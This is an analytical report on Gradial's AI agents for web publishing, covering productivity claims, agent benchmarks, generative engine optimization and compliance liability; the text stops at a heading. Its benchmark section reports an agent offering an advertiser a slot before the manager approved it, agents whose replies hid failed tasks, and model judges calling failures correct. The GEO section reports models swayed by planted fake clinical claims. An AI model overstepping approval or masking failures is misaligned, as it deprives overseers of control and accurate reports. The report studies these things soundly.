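Suppose a web team needs exactly one hour for each page and receives one every 75 minutes on average. A new page waits two hours on average. With agents, the team spends only half an hour checking each draft, but one draft in 20 has a fault that the team misses and that takes eight hours to repair. The average work per page falls from 60 minutes to 54, yet the average wait rises to five and a half hours. If a repair took two hours instead of eight, the wait would fall to about 25 minutes. The benefit to a Gradial customer therefore depends heavily on how often pages need repair and how long repairs take, and Gradial's customers have published neither number.

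Bartolucci and Vivo also show that reviewers with a long queue have good reason to check less, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. Something similar happened at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts the pull requests, or batches of code changes submitted for review, from 802 of its developers. Output per developer nearly doubled, but only in the tenth month. It rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use.

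The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated reviews soon covered more of the code than human reviews, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the lighter review had done no visible harm by April 2026. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. Still, the study suggests that Gradial's customers could see large gains in output after several months, and that reviewers' capacity would probably be the next limit on output.

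### What 99 percent accuracy would mean

The accuracy claims are harder to assess than the time savings because none of them has a unit. Pappas told Axios the rate for T-Mobile was 99 percent. AWS's case study gives 99.9 percent for both T-Mobile and AWS, which would mean a tenth as many errors. Anthropic says the bulk updates had "perfect accuracy". The T-Mobile story cites "100% confidence in governed execution", which describes how the customer feels. Gradial's customer page labels its quality figure for T-Mobile a "target".

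If accuracy is measured per page, then at 99 percent AWS would publish about 100 faulty pages a year out of 10,000. If it is measured per component, and each page has 30 components with independent errors, about 2,600 pages would contain at least one error. At 99.9 percent accuracy per component, about 300 would. If errors cluster, for example because one wrong rule affects several parts of a page, fewer pages would be faulty but each faulty page would have more errors.

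T-Mobile's staff spent nearly 80 hours on QA in the pilot. If the 99 percent accuracy figure was measured after that, it reflects the combined work of people and agents, and the agents alone may have done much worse. None of the sources gives an error rate for the old manual process either, so the agents could be more or less accurate than the people they replaced.

A claim of 99.9 percent accuracy also needs a lot of data. If a checker examines 300 components and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 error-free components. A large bulk update could easily contain that many, but Anthropic doesn't give the size of the one it calls perfect.

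### Independent tests of agents

Tests of other agents on simple office tasks make high accuracy believable. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 language models on 690 tasks in a simulated office with email, a calendar, customer records, web statistics and a project board. It graded each task by comparing the final records with the correct ones. The best model in 2024 completed 43 percent of the tasks. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent, and harmful mistakes, such as an email to the wrong person, had fallen from 26 percent of tasks to 1.9 percent.

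Styles and Miller caution that a real office is messier than their simulation, and that newer models may have seen the tasks during training, because the tasks have been public since 2024. They also made the test fairer, which raised the 2024 model's score by eight points when they reran it. The search tools returned at most five results, and models still sometimes mistook those five for the complete list. If a Gradial agent did this during a bulk update, it would edit some pages correctly and leave the rest out of date.

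Scores are lower on longer procedures with stricter rules. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tested agents on customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track sales and customer service. Leading agents completed about 58 percent of tasks that needed a single exchange and 35 percent of those that needed several. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks, all with several exchanges, and the systems fully completed between 64 and 84 percent. Agents have clearly improved, but the two tests differ too much to measure exactly by how much. Banerjee and colleagues work for Salesforce, which sells CRM software and agents.

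To pass a task, an agent had to take the right actions and leave protected records alone. In one case, an agent gave a correct reply and called the correct tools but checked out a purchase twice, which doubled the customer's loyalty points. In 650 attempts across the sixteen systems, the agent failed the task but still gave the customer an acceptable reply. A Gradial customer who reads only the agent's report on a ticket could miss such an error. Only about 20 of the 555 tasks concern marketing, too few to show how well agents handle it.

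Banerjee and colleagues also ran the whole test three times. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5 percent and completed 78 percent of the tasks in all three runs. If its failures were spread randomly across the tasks, that second figure would be only about 63 percent. It therefore tends to fail on the same tasks, and a company can give those to people.

Agents have more trouble with work that depends on other people. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 simulated workdays in which the work was easy but colleagues had their own goals and authority. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, completed 68 percent of the days without a fault on a single attempt and 50 percent on all three attempts. On average, agents passed 93 percent of the checks on technical work but 70 percent of those that depended on other people. In one scenario, Astra had to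 rearrange a television schedule. On two of three attempts, it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it.

Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so the scores understate how well agents do on ordinary days. Professionals working alone also found the tasks hard and completed 6 percent of the days without a fault, though they were new to the company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time.

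Gradial's design avoids much of this difficulty. Its agents receive a defined task, save a draft and send it through a fixed approval process, so they have fewer chances to promise something they shouldn't. Page assembly also resembles the technical checks that agents usually pass. A harness made for one kind of work could do better still, but a commercial harness doesn't guarantee that. Devin, a software agent from Cognition, completed 35 percent of the same workdays.

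Barres and colleagues also ran an experiment that is relevant to Gradial's automated QA. They asked five models whether an agent had handled a workday well, without showing them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to only 22 to 38 percent of the days that the agents had failed. In the advertiser's case, they often described the unapproved offer and called it correct. This supports Gradial's practice of having customers write explicit quality rules, because a model asked only whether a page looks good may make the same mistakes as the model that built it.

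### Measured savings elsewhere

Controlled studies of AI in related kinds of work find smaller savings than Gradial's customers report. The study closest to web production is Figma's randomized trial of its own AI design tool, Figma Make. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 50 designers and 50 product managers to work with or without the tool. All had to make the same three changes to a social media app, such as adding an entry to a settings menu. A moderator stopped the clock only when the result matched a reference picture.

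Among the people who finished, those with the tool took about 20 percent less time on average across the three tasks. Product managers saved the most time. Professional designers' overall saving was small or uncertain, depending on the statistical model, and they were clearly faster only on the hardest task. The modest result is more credible because Figma had an interest in a larger one.

A 20 percent saving in this trial doesn't rule out an 80 percent saving at T-Mobile. Figma's participants stayed with each task and steered the tool with several prompts, while a Gradial customer can hand over hundreds of similar edits at once. But Figma counted the time people spent waiting for the tool and correcting it, on tasks it had fixed in advance. Gradial's published results come from customers and projects selected after the fact, which nearly always look better than the average.

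Faster production also doesn't guarantee better marketing. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared ads made by human-AI teams with ads made by human teams in a field test. The people working with AI made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text. Their ads had better text but worse pictures, and performed about as well overall as the human teams' ads.

Surveys of whole companies show even less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The responses date from November 2025 to January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity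 by 1.4 percent over the next three.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who reported more favorable results, mostly gains from innovation and higher demand. The survey also suggests that these gains have been slow to appear in revenue. Neither survey rules out a large saving in one department. If making web pages takes up half a percent of a company's working time, cutting that work by 90 percent saves 0.45 percent of the company's working time, which few executives would notice. This also limits how much Gradial can reduce a customer's overall costs.

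### What a sound trial would measure

Gradial advises marketing leaders who use AWS to start with a pilot of 60 to 90 days on one workflow. That is long enough for a useful trial if the customer decides beforehand which jobs count and assigns them at random to the agents or to the existing process. Otherwise, staff may give the agents the easier jobs.

If a company assigned individual tickets, both groups would share the same lawyers and reviewers. If the agents sent the lawyers many drafts, the manual pages would also wait longer, making the agents look better by comparison. The manual group could also benefit from the agents. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an experiment at the online retailer Alibaba in which customer service workers supervised agents on simple chats. The workers then gave more attention to the harder chats they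 still handled themselves. A company with several web teams could avoid most of these effects by assigning whole teams, each with its own reviewers.

The main measure should be the time from request to publication, for the slowest jobs as well as the typical one. The company should also record everyone's working hours, including time spent writing instructions, checking drafts and repairing pages after launch. The results have to include jobs the agents fail to finish, because leaving them out would make the agents look faster, a problem that Stewart and colleagues acknowledge in their own trial. The calculation should also include the cost of setting up the software, spread over the pages it will later produce.

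In an August 2024 experiment at Alibaba, chats became shorter on average, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kind of chats that the agents handled, so measuring speed alone would have been misleading. The models were much weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect is out of date. An equivalent test of quality for web pages would have reviewers grade finished pages without knowing who made them, and would count the faults per page before and after human review.

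Testing for a change in accuracy takes a larger trial than testing for a change in speed. If the agents really cut working time by 80 percent, a few dozen pages would probably be enough to show it. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 2,300 pages in each of two groups to detect a fall in the share of faulty pages from 2 percent to 1 percent. At 10,000 pages a year, AWS makes about 2,500 in 90 days, so it would need nearly six months to make the 4,600 pages required.

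## Does rewriting web pages change what AI assistants say about a brand?

Gradial argues that a web page's ability to bring in customers increasingly depends on AI assistants such as ChatGPT, because buyers now ask them what to buy. Its June announcement gives the example of someone who types "best health insurance for small businesses" and gets a direct answer instead of a list of links. An insurer missing from that answer has lost the buyer, however well its website ranks on Google. Gradial adds that the models behind these answers keep changing, so a company that takes three or four days to update a page can't keep up.

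Influencing what AI assistants say about a brand is a reason to buy Gradial's software only if editing a web page changes their answers and quick edits work better than slow ones. Research partly supports the first claim but gives little support to the second.

### How many buyers see AI answers

Gradial doesn't say how many people choose health insurance this way. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are easier to count. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites one that tracked 55,393 trending searches over 40 days. Summaries appeared for 13.7 percent of all searches but 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. Another study found summaries for 51.5 percent of a more representative sample, so the rate depends heavily on which searches researchers count.

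Pew Research Center reported in July 2025 that Google users clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits without one. Fewer clicks make a brand's mention in the AI answer more important but also harder to value, because a buyer who reads the answer and then phones an insurer, for example, never appears in the insurer's website statistics.

Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, report that ChatGPT sent 3.5 times as many visits to unoptimized pages on their company's site in May 2026 as in January.

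### What Gradial's agent does

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is marketers' term for changing content so that AI assistants mention or cite a brand more often. Gradial launched a GEO agent in March 2026. TechIntelPro's *Gradial Launches GEO Agent for Automated AI Search Optimization* (2026), which draws on Gradial's press release, reports that the agent monitors which brands ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommend and cite. For the insurance question, it might find that the assistants keep citing a rival's page that compares plans by number of employees, and that Gradial's customer has no such page.

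The agent then drafts the missing page or edits an existing one. It simulates how the content would appear in an assistant's answer and publishes it through the CMS, subject to the customer's approval process. Afterward it asks the assistants the same questions again.

Gradial says competing products stop at recommendations. Optimizely's GEO Auditor agent does, checking a page and returning a prioritized list of improvements for somebody else to make. TechIntelPro quotes Anish Chadalavada, Gradial's chief growth officer, as saying that marketing teams "need more than insights about where they're missing visibility". This is a fair point about workload, but publishing recommended changes faster only helps if the recommendations are right.

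### How an assistant comes to name a brand

An assistant can name a brand because its language model learned about it in training, or because it searched the web to answer the user and found a page that mentions it. Chen and Koudas (2026) measured both routes in *What Drives AI Citations?*. They collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, most of them about home internet providers in the United States and the rest about specialized business software. They then sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini again in a way that let them see the assistants' searches.

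ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had just retrieved. But in 46 percent of the cases where it named an internet provider that the user hadn't mentioned, no cited page contained the name. Those mentions probably came largely from the model's memory.

Editing a page can change what an assistant retrieves as soon as its search system picks up the new version, which may take days or weeks. Answers the assistant gives without searching can reflect the edit only after the developer trains a model on newer text, and even then the page is a tiny part of everything written about the brand.

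A model's memory of a brand can also hurt the company. Chen and Koudas gave the models the same product profiles with and without brand names. ChatGPT put Spectrum, a cable company, in its top three less often when the name was visible, a drop of 33 percentage points. A better product page would not remove that handicap. The experiment used the small, cheap models that developers can rent, so the effect in the consumer version of ChatGPT may differ.

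How much an AI assistant relies on memory rather than web search depends on how well known a brand is. Without searching, ChatGPT's model named the large internet providers for 61 to 72 percent of the questions about their market, but the small software vendors for only 2 to 16 percent of theirs. Prudential and Vanguard probably resemble the internet providers, so editing pages may do less for Gradial's typical customer than for a startup.

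The effect also depends on whose pages an assistant cites. According to TechIntelPro, Gradial believes a brand's website remains the primary source of truth for AI models. In the home internet market, 64 percent of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own sites, but only 17 percent of Gemini's did. Gemini mostly cited third-party pages, including Reddit threads, which Gradial can't edit.

### Where the 40 percent figure comes from

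Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO* and reported its most quoted figure, a gain in visibility of up to 40 percent. They gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, 10,000 questions with the top five Google results for each. Then they rewrote one of the five pages, for example by adding statistics or quotations, and compared the answers.

Their main measure of a page's visibility was its share of the words in the answer, with more weight for sentences near the top:

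visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / total words,

where the sum covers the sentences that cite the page. As Martinez explains, adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3 to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of 41 percent. It did not make anyone 41 percent more likely to find, click or buy anything. The rewritten page was always one of the five in front of the model, so the test left out the search that has to find the page first.

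Martinez expresses the whole process as a product of probabilities:

P(cited) = P(assistant searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved).

Suppose an assistant searches the web for 70 percent of insurance questions, retrieves an insurer's page in 10 percent of those searches and, when it retrieves the page, cites it 12 percent of the time. The page is then cited in 0.84 percent of answers. A rewrite that makes citation 40 percent more likely raises this to 1.18 percent. If the new wording also makes retrieval a third less likely, the figure falls to 0.78 percent, which is lower than before the rewrite.

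### Tests that include competition and search

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewrites on more than 16,000 documents in six areas, including retail products, video games and news. It measured how much earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite. Only three of 54 combinations of method and area produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method, adding a summary at the top of the page, moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average, while putting the unedited page first in the list the model read moved them up by 2.77. Both models are old, but later work also finds that position matters.

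Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added the missing search step in *SAGEO Arena*. They built a search engine over 171,003 web documents, rewrote one page at a time and ran the same search again. Rewriting the body text made a page 9 percent less likely on average to reach the top 20 results and 6 percent less likely to be cited. Some rewrites replaced everyday words with rare ones ("sleeping" became "somnolence"), so the pages no longer matched what people type. Rewriting only the title, description, headings and data labels raised retrieval by 22 percent and citations by 2 percent.

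These results are probably too pessimistic for a company like the insurer. Kim and colleagues started with pages that had already reached the final ten, so rewriting could remove a page from the ten but not add one. The average loss in retrieval was 9 percent with their main search engine, which matched keywords, but only 2 percent with one that matched meaning. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's ranking follows meaning more than exact words. Kim and colleagues also designed a rewriting method for every stage of the search, and it raised the share of pages cited from 50 to 58 percent.

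### Which edits help

GEO consultants often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions. Across all websites, Chen and Koudas found that pages with such a block received 18 percent more citations. But popular sites use these blocks more, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages on the same site. The advantages of summary boxes, author details and the hidden labels that describe a page to search engines disappeared too.

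A close match between the page and the question did help. Among pages on the same site, those with a better-matching title or paragraph received about 15 percent more citations for each standard deviation of improvement. The effect was weaker on the providers' own sites, but a good match still strongly distinguished the pages that assistants cited from those they never cited. This is the best evidence for Gradial's agent, because it suggests that an insurer with no page about small-business plans could gain by publishing one. However, the finding is only a correlation, and Chen and Koudas run the monitoring service that collected the data.

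Together, the page features measured in the study explained 2.8 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same site. How often and how high ChatGPT's own search ranked a page explained 32 percent. A page's Google ranking was little help in predicting its ranking in ChatGPT's search, since 97 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were not among Google's top 50 results for the same searches.

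Layout seems to affect how often an answer cites a page more than whether it cites the page at all. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded an AI agent's searches, changed one retrieved page from continuous prose to headings and lists, and had the model write its answer again. The structured version received half a citation more per answer, on top of an average of 2.7. Its probability of being cited at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, but that increase could be due to chance. Better structure could therefore make an insurer more prominent in answers that already cite it, but the evidence that it would get the insurer cited in other answers is weaker.

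### Tests on live assistants

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published pages for 80 fictional brands, each with an original product and five rewritten versions. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to read and rank the six versions. The one produced by the CORE rewriting method ranked first 66 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. The other four methods did far worse.

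This shows that text alone can greatly change a live assistant's ranking. But Kong and colleagues gave the assistants the page addresses, so the pages didn't have to compete for retrieval. They had also tuned CORE's text using ChatGPT's rankings of the same products. Every method rewrote the customer reviews along with the product description, and an honest company can't rewrite its reviews. The method that adds statistics would also be a problem for a bank or insurer, because an automated check flagged all 80 of its descriptions for numbers that the product specifications contradicted or did not support.

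The experiment is also a reason to be careful with simulations like the one in Gradial's agent. When Kong and colleagues gave the same text to a Claude model without web access, it usually ranked CORE's version last. The rankings from DeepSeek's model were much closer to ChatGPT's. A simulation that uses the wrong model can therefore predict the opposite of what a live assistant will do. Gradial has not published how its simulation works or how often it is right.

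Watanabe and Nakayashiki measured actual visits to the website of their company, Glasp, which has hundreds of thousands of pages that answer questions about YouTube videos. In January 2026, Glasp began rewriting these pages' titles as questions, putting short answers at the top, merging duplicates and adding pages that AI companies' web crawlers had requested but not found. By May, visits from ChatGPT to these pages had grown 6.1 times, but visits to the rest of the site had grown 3.5 times without these changes.

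After allowing for earlier trends, they estimate that the changes multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.31 to 2.54. They also looked for similar jumps at dates when nothing had happened, and found some almost as large (p = 0.16). The effect may well be real, but crediting GEO with the full sixfold growth would greatly overstate it.

### Gradial's test on itself

Gradial's main published evidence is a test on its own website. Hartford (2026) writes in *We Took Our GEO Mention Rate from 2% to 26%* that assistants mentioned Gradial in 2 to 3 percent of answers to questions about marketing software, and in about 26 percent four weeks later. Only Adobe, HubSpot and Salesforce were mentioned more often.

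A rise this large is unlikely to be chance unless Gradial asked very few questions, but Hartford doesn't say how many it asked. Hartford also doesn't report results for questions that the changes did not target, and a new model version or press coverage of Gradial could have contributed to the rise. Hartford credits most of the gain to a redesign of the whole site by Gradial's designers and writers, who used the agent's findings. The test is therefore more informative about the agent's diagnosis than about automatic fixes, which Gradial says no competitor offers.

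Gradial is also a small vendor in a specialized market, where AI assistants' answers depend more on search and less on the model's memory. In the software market that Chen and Koudas studied, a better-matching title was associated with 34 percent more citations for vendors' own pages, compared with 7 percent more for internet providers' pages. Prudential shouldn't expect the same increase as Gradial.

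### Does speed help?

Hartford argues for speed, saying that 40 to 60 percent of cited sources can change within a month. Independent measurements also show rapid change, but much of it is unrelated to edits. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of ChatGPT the same 80 questions 20 times each. Between 41 and 45 percent of the pages its searches returned for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. ChatGPT rewords its search each time, so a page can drop out of an answer and return the next day even if no one has edited it.

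This can make useless edits look successful. Suppose an assistant names an insurer in 20 percent of its answers to each of 100 questions. If the agent asks each question once, it will find about 80 gaps. If it then edits pages to address all 80 and asks those questions again, the insurer will appear in about 16 of the new answers even if the edits did nothing. To avoid this, Gradial would have to ask each question many times before and after an edit and leave some gaps alone for comparison. One study that Martinez reviews suggests seven or eight repetitions as a starting point. Gradial hasn't said how many it uses.

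Speed matters when facts change, such as an interest rate or insurance premium. But for an ordinary page about small-business plans, no published test compares an edit made in an hour with the same edit made in four days.

### Six insurers and three places

An AI assistant's answer has room for only a few brands. If an assistant recommends three of six similar insurers in each answer, 100 answers contain 300 recommendations, or 50 per insurer. If one insurer improves its pages and rises to 80, the other five share the remaining 220 and fall to 44 each. If all six improve their pages equally, each returns to 50 after paying for the work.

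None of them can safely stop, though. If five optimize and the sixth doesn't, it might fall to 20 while the others get 56. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each company does better by optimizing, whatever the others do, but all would save money if none did.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three language models to recommend one skincare product from a list of one famous brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications. The models always chose the famous brand. When the researchers added made-up clinical evidence to one invented brand's description, the models chose that brand 80 percent of the time. When all nine descriptions included such evidence, the models chose the famous brand 94 percent of the time and each invented brand less than 1 percent of the time on average. When only some of the invented brands had such claims, the models never chose an invented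 brand without them.

Real answers are less extreme, because real products differ and assistants find their own sources. However, Puerto and colleagues also found that the average gain from honest rewrites shrank toward zero as more competitors used the same method. Gradial's published customers include two competitors, US Bank and Wells Fargo. If both used the GEO agent for questions about the same kind of account, their gains would partly cancel out. Gradial could still earn money from both, because each would have a reason to keep paying as long as the other did.

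### What the search and AI companies allow

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, but it labels them, places them below the answer and says they don't influence it, according to Chu and Hou. Chu and Hou argue that this gives brands a stronger reason to try to influence the answer itself.

Search companies encourage some of that work. Their guidelines have long recommended clear titles, descriptions and headings, the same elements that helped retrieval in the test by Kim and colleagues. In 2025, Google told website owners that appearing in its AI answers required no optimization beyond ordinary good practice. GEO sellers can reply that ChatGPT's search returns very different pages from Google's, so Google's advice may not apply to ChatGPT.

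In March 2024, Google added "scaled content abuse" to its spam policies, meaning the creation of many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping readers. The rule applies whether people or software write the pages, and Google can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. A company could publish one useful page comparing small-business health plans without breaking the rule, but might break it with fifty nearly identical pages for bakeries, dentists, florists and other businesses. An agent that writes a page for every gap it finds could produce those fifty pages in an afternoon. Hartford says Gradial avoided mass production on its own site by changing a small number of pages instead of publishing hundreds.

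## Who is answerable for what the agents publish?

Advertising law, like Google's spam policy, makes no exception for pages that software writes. A bank that advertises the wrong savings rate is responsible for the mistake even if an AI agent wrote the page, so it needs to know which decisions its employees still make.

### What people still decide

The press reports mentioned earlier differ on this point, and Gradial and AWS each describe it in their own way.

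| Account | What the agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Draft updates, route them for approval and publish them | Approve, through the customer's existing process |
| GeekWire | Draft and publish fixes "automatically" | Approve, through existing chains, but without filing an agency ticket |
| SiliconANGLE | Fix the problem, get approval and publish | Nothing, for fixes to AI answers |
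| Gradial's June announcement | Ship "the recommended fix directly" | Set the guidelines and approvals that the agents follow |
| Julia White of AWS, in The Current | Help to build the page | Review it |

Most of these accounts are compatible. Each change has to be requested, made, approved and released, and software can do everything except the approval. GeekWire's description of work without an agency ticket concerns only the request. Gradial uses "directly" to contrast its product with tools that only recommend changes. SiliconANGLE's version is the exception, because without any human involvement another program would have to give the approval. Gradial's publicity encouraged that reading by promising that fixes "get implemented immediately" in its launch text for the GEO agent, which appears in The Agile Brand Guide's *Gradial Launches GEO Agent With Built-In Execution*.

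The product documentation is more cautious. Gradial says a person must explicitly approve every action if a customer lets the agents publish. Gradial's *From Analysis to Action* says fixes from the GEO agent also wait in the CMS for review.

In Adobe Experience Manager, a reviewer first checks the isolated copy of the page. Someone then "promotes" the copy, which moves its changes to the original page, and publishes that page as a separate step. According to Gradial's *Working with AEM Launches*, the software checks before promotion whether a colleague has edited the original in the meantime. If so, it reports the conflict instead of overwriting the colleague's work.

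Gradial says its agents cannot publish without explicit permission, but the account they use for these copies needs the "Replicate" right on the original pages, which in Adobe's system allows it to send them to the public site. The barrier to publishing therefore seems to depend partly on Gradial's software, and a cautious bank would want Adobe's system to block unapproved publishing too.

Approval also protects a company only if the approver has time to read and knows the rules. Users can promote many copies at once. At two minutes each, 300 pages would take ten hours to check, and the software developers described earlier increasingly approved changes without comment as the number of changes grew. Gradial's documentation for the GEO agent describes an invented payments company in which an audit flags 47 pages and two people run the whole program. They may be good marketers but unable to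 judge a claim about fees.

Gradial's *AEM Content Authoring Automation* (2026) recommends sending legal, brand and accessibility questions to the people accountable for them, and treating approval and release as separate decisions. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by their impact and how easy they are to reverse, so that some need no review, some only a notification and some an approval. For example, a bank could let an agent correct a typo on its careers page and notify the editor, but require approval for any change to an interest rate.

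### Why regulated companies came early

Doug Tallmadge told Axios that health care and financial companies valued being able to write compliance rules into the workflow, so that agents consistently apply requirements people may overlook. These companies also tend to have more reviewers and therefore longer review queues, which agents could shorten. Much of their small print is standard text, which is easier to automate.

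The rules explain the demand. Under the Truth in Savings Act, a US bank that advertises a specific rate must state the annual percentage yield (APY), how long it applies, and any minimum balance or opening deposit. The bank must also warn that fees could reduce the earnings, and make all these disclosures clear and conspicuous. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has long required a qualified supervisor to approve most of a broker's advertising to the public before its first use, so a marketer's approval is not enough. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expects investment advisers to be able to substantiate the facts in their advertisements.

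Several regulators oversee health companies' marketing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects scientific evidence for health claims. The Food and Drug Administration requires prescription drug advertisements to balance benefits with risks. The health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a hospital to get a patient's permission before using medical records for marketing. Medicare requires specific disclaimers from the private insurers that sell its plans.

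Gradial says customers can set its quality checks to look for required disclosures, prohibited claims and standard wording that must match an approved version exactly. The software applies these rules to every job instead of a sample. If 20 of a bank's 1,000 pages lack a disclosure, a reviewer who reads 100 pages at random will find two on average, while a working rule will find all 20. Agents can also apply a lawyer's tracked changes from a Word document, which avoids retyping errors.

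### A disclosure on a savings page

Suppose the bank from the earlier example now pays 4.25 percent APY on balances of $10,000 or more, and its lawyers have approved one paragraph of small print for the account. A fixed rule can detect some mistakes on the page much better than others.

| Mistake on the page | Would a fixed rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| The small print is missing | Yes, by searching for the approved paragraph |
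| The small print omits the warning about fees | Yes, by comparing it with the approved wording |
| The headline says 4.52 percent | Yes, if the rule can look up the current rate |
| The small print belongs to another account | Only if the page's records identify the right account |
| The small print is pale and far below the headline | Partly, because software can measure contrast and distance but not whether readers notice the text |
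| The headline promises "4.25% on every dollar" | No, unless somebody thought to prohibit that phrase |

The last page contains every required word but is still misleading, because a customer with $5,000 would not earn the advertised rate. A lawyer would probably notice the problem at once. A language model might also detect it if asked to compare every headline with the account's conditions. Asking it only to check the page for compliance would be riskier, since the models in the workday test missed most failures without a list of checks.

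The FTC's *Decision and Order* in a 2025 case against accessiBe, a seller of accessibility software, shows how much judgment "clearly and conspicuously" can require. Under the order's definition, a disclosure must be "difficult to miss", ordinary consumers must understand it, and nothing else in the message may contradict it. Where the order also requires a disclosure to be close to a claim, a link or a pop-up does not count. The definition binds accessiBe, not banks, but a bank's reviewer has to ask similar questions.

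Reusable text adds another risk. Gradial says an update to a shared block of text changes every page that uses it, so a reviewer who looks only at the savings page may also be approving a change to the mortgage pages.

### Who pays for a mistake

The company whose product a page advertises is normally liable for what the page says, even when software changed it. The FTC does not have to prove that an advertiser intended to deceive anyone, so blaming the agent is no defense. The FTC has also pursued advertising agencies that helped make an advertisement they knew or should have known was deceptive. It could try the same argument against a software company whose agents write the copy, but the advertiser would still be liable.

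Gradial's standard contract leaves nearly all of this risk with the customer. In its *Terms of Service*, Gradial disclaims all liability for AI output and tells customers to check the output's accuracy, including by human review where appropriate. Customers are solely responsible for the legality and accuracy of the content they submit. Gradial promises to cover certain patent, copyright and trade secret claims against its technology, but not claims arising from the agents' output.

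The contract also limits Gradial's total liability to the customer's direct losses, up to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If a bank pays $600,000 a year and a wrong rate costs it $2 million in refunds and penalties, it could recover at most $600,000. It might recover nothing, because the disclaimer for AI output overrides the rest of the contract. These terms are ordinary for business software, and a large bank may well negotiate better ones.

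Another clause forbids Gradial's customers to upload government-regulated data, including health information protected by HIPAA and sensitive financial information. Under these terms, Kaiser Permanente could have an agent update a public page about flu vaccines but could not give it a list of patients for an email campaign. The restriction matters more as Gradial moves from websites into email, where programs such as Braze and Salesforce Marketing Cloud hold data about individuals.

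Gradial promises more in its sales material than in its documentation. *Transform financial content workflows with always-on compliance* tells financial companies to say goodbye to "weeks-long legal and regulatory review chains" and promises "compliant and ready-to-publish content". Compliance officers should rely instead on Gradial's documentation for regulated industries, which says that the company supports such reviews and does not bypass them, does not guarantee compliance with any particular regulation, and leaves final sign-off to the customer.

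### The claim of 100 percent compliance

In its June announcement, Gradial said its customers had improved their speed "while maintaining 100% brand and WCAG compliance". Nobody can assess the brand claim without each customer's rules, but the WCAG claim is testable because WCAG is a public standard. Accessibility also matters legally, since disabled people can sue companies over inaccessible websites.

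Software can easily tell whether an image has a text description, but judging the description is harder. A photograph of a couple at a kitchen table might be described as "image 4", which would pass a simple check but wouldn't tell a blind visitor what the photograph shows. Gradial's *Accessibility Reports* marks some results "Incomplete" and leaves them for a person to decide. These include the quality of image descriptions, the order in which a screen reader reads the page, and whether hidden labels work as intended.

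Estimates of the share of faults that automated checks find vary with the pages tested and the method of counting. In 2017, Britain's Government Digital Service built a web page with more than 140 deliberate faults, and the best tool it tested found about 40 percent of them. Deque, which sells accessibility software, reported in 2021 that automated tests found 57 percent of nearly 300,000 faults in audits of its customers' pages. Deque's figure is higher partly because common faults, such as poor color contrast, are easy for software to detect and appear many times, while the British page contained a wide range of faults, including rare ones.

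Even with the higher figure, a 57 percent chance of finding each fault independently of the others, a checker will find all three faults on a page only 19 percent of the time. Deque University's *List of Axe HTML 4.13 rules*, a guide to Deque's automated tests, says that "Manual checks are also required."

Language models could find more accessibility problems than fixed rules can, because a model that can process images can also judge whether "image 4" describes the kitchen photograph. Anthropic says Claude helps Gradial check pages against WCAG 2.2. But Gradial hasn't published a detection rate or an outside audit of its customers' pages, and it still tells customers to have a person judge image descriptions.

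Gradial also can't repair everything it finds. It says content authors have to send problems with brand colors, keyboard navigation and interactive elements to designers or developers. WCAG applies to whole pages, so if an agent adds an accessible paragraph to a page whose menu traps keyboard users, the page still fails. Gradial's 100 percent figure could be accurate if it means that every update passed the automated checks, but it is very unlikely to be true if it means that every page meets WCAG.

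### The case against accessiBe

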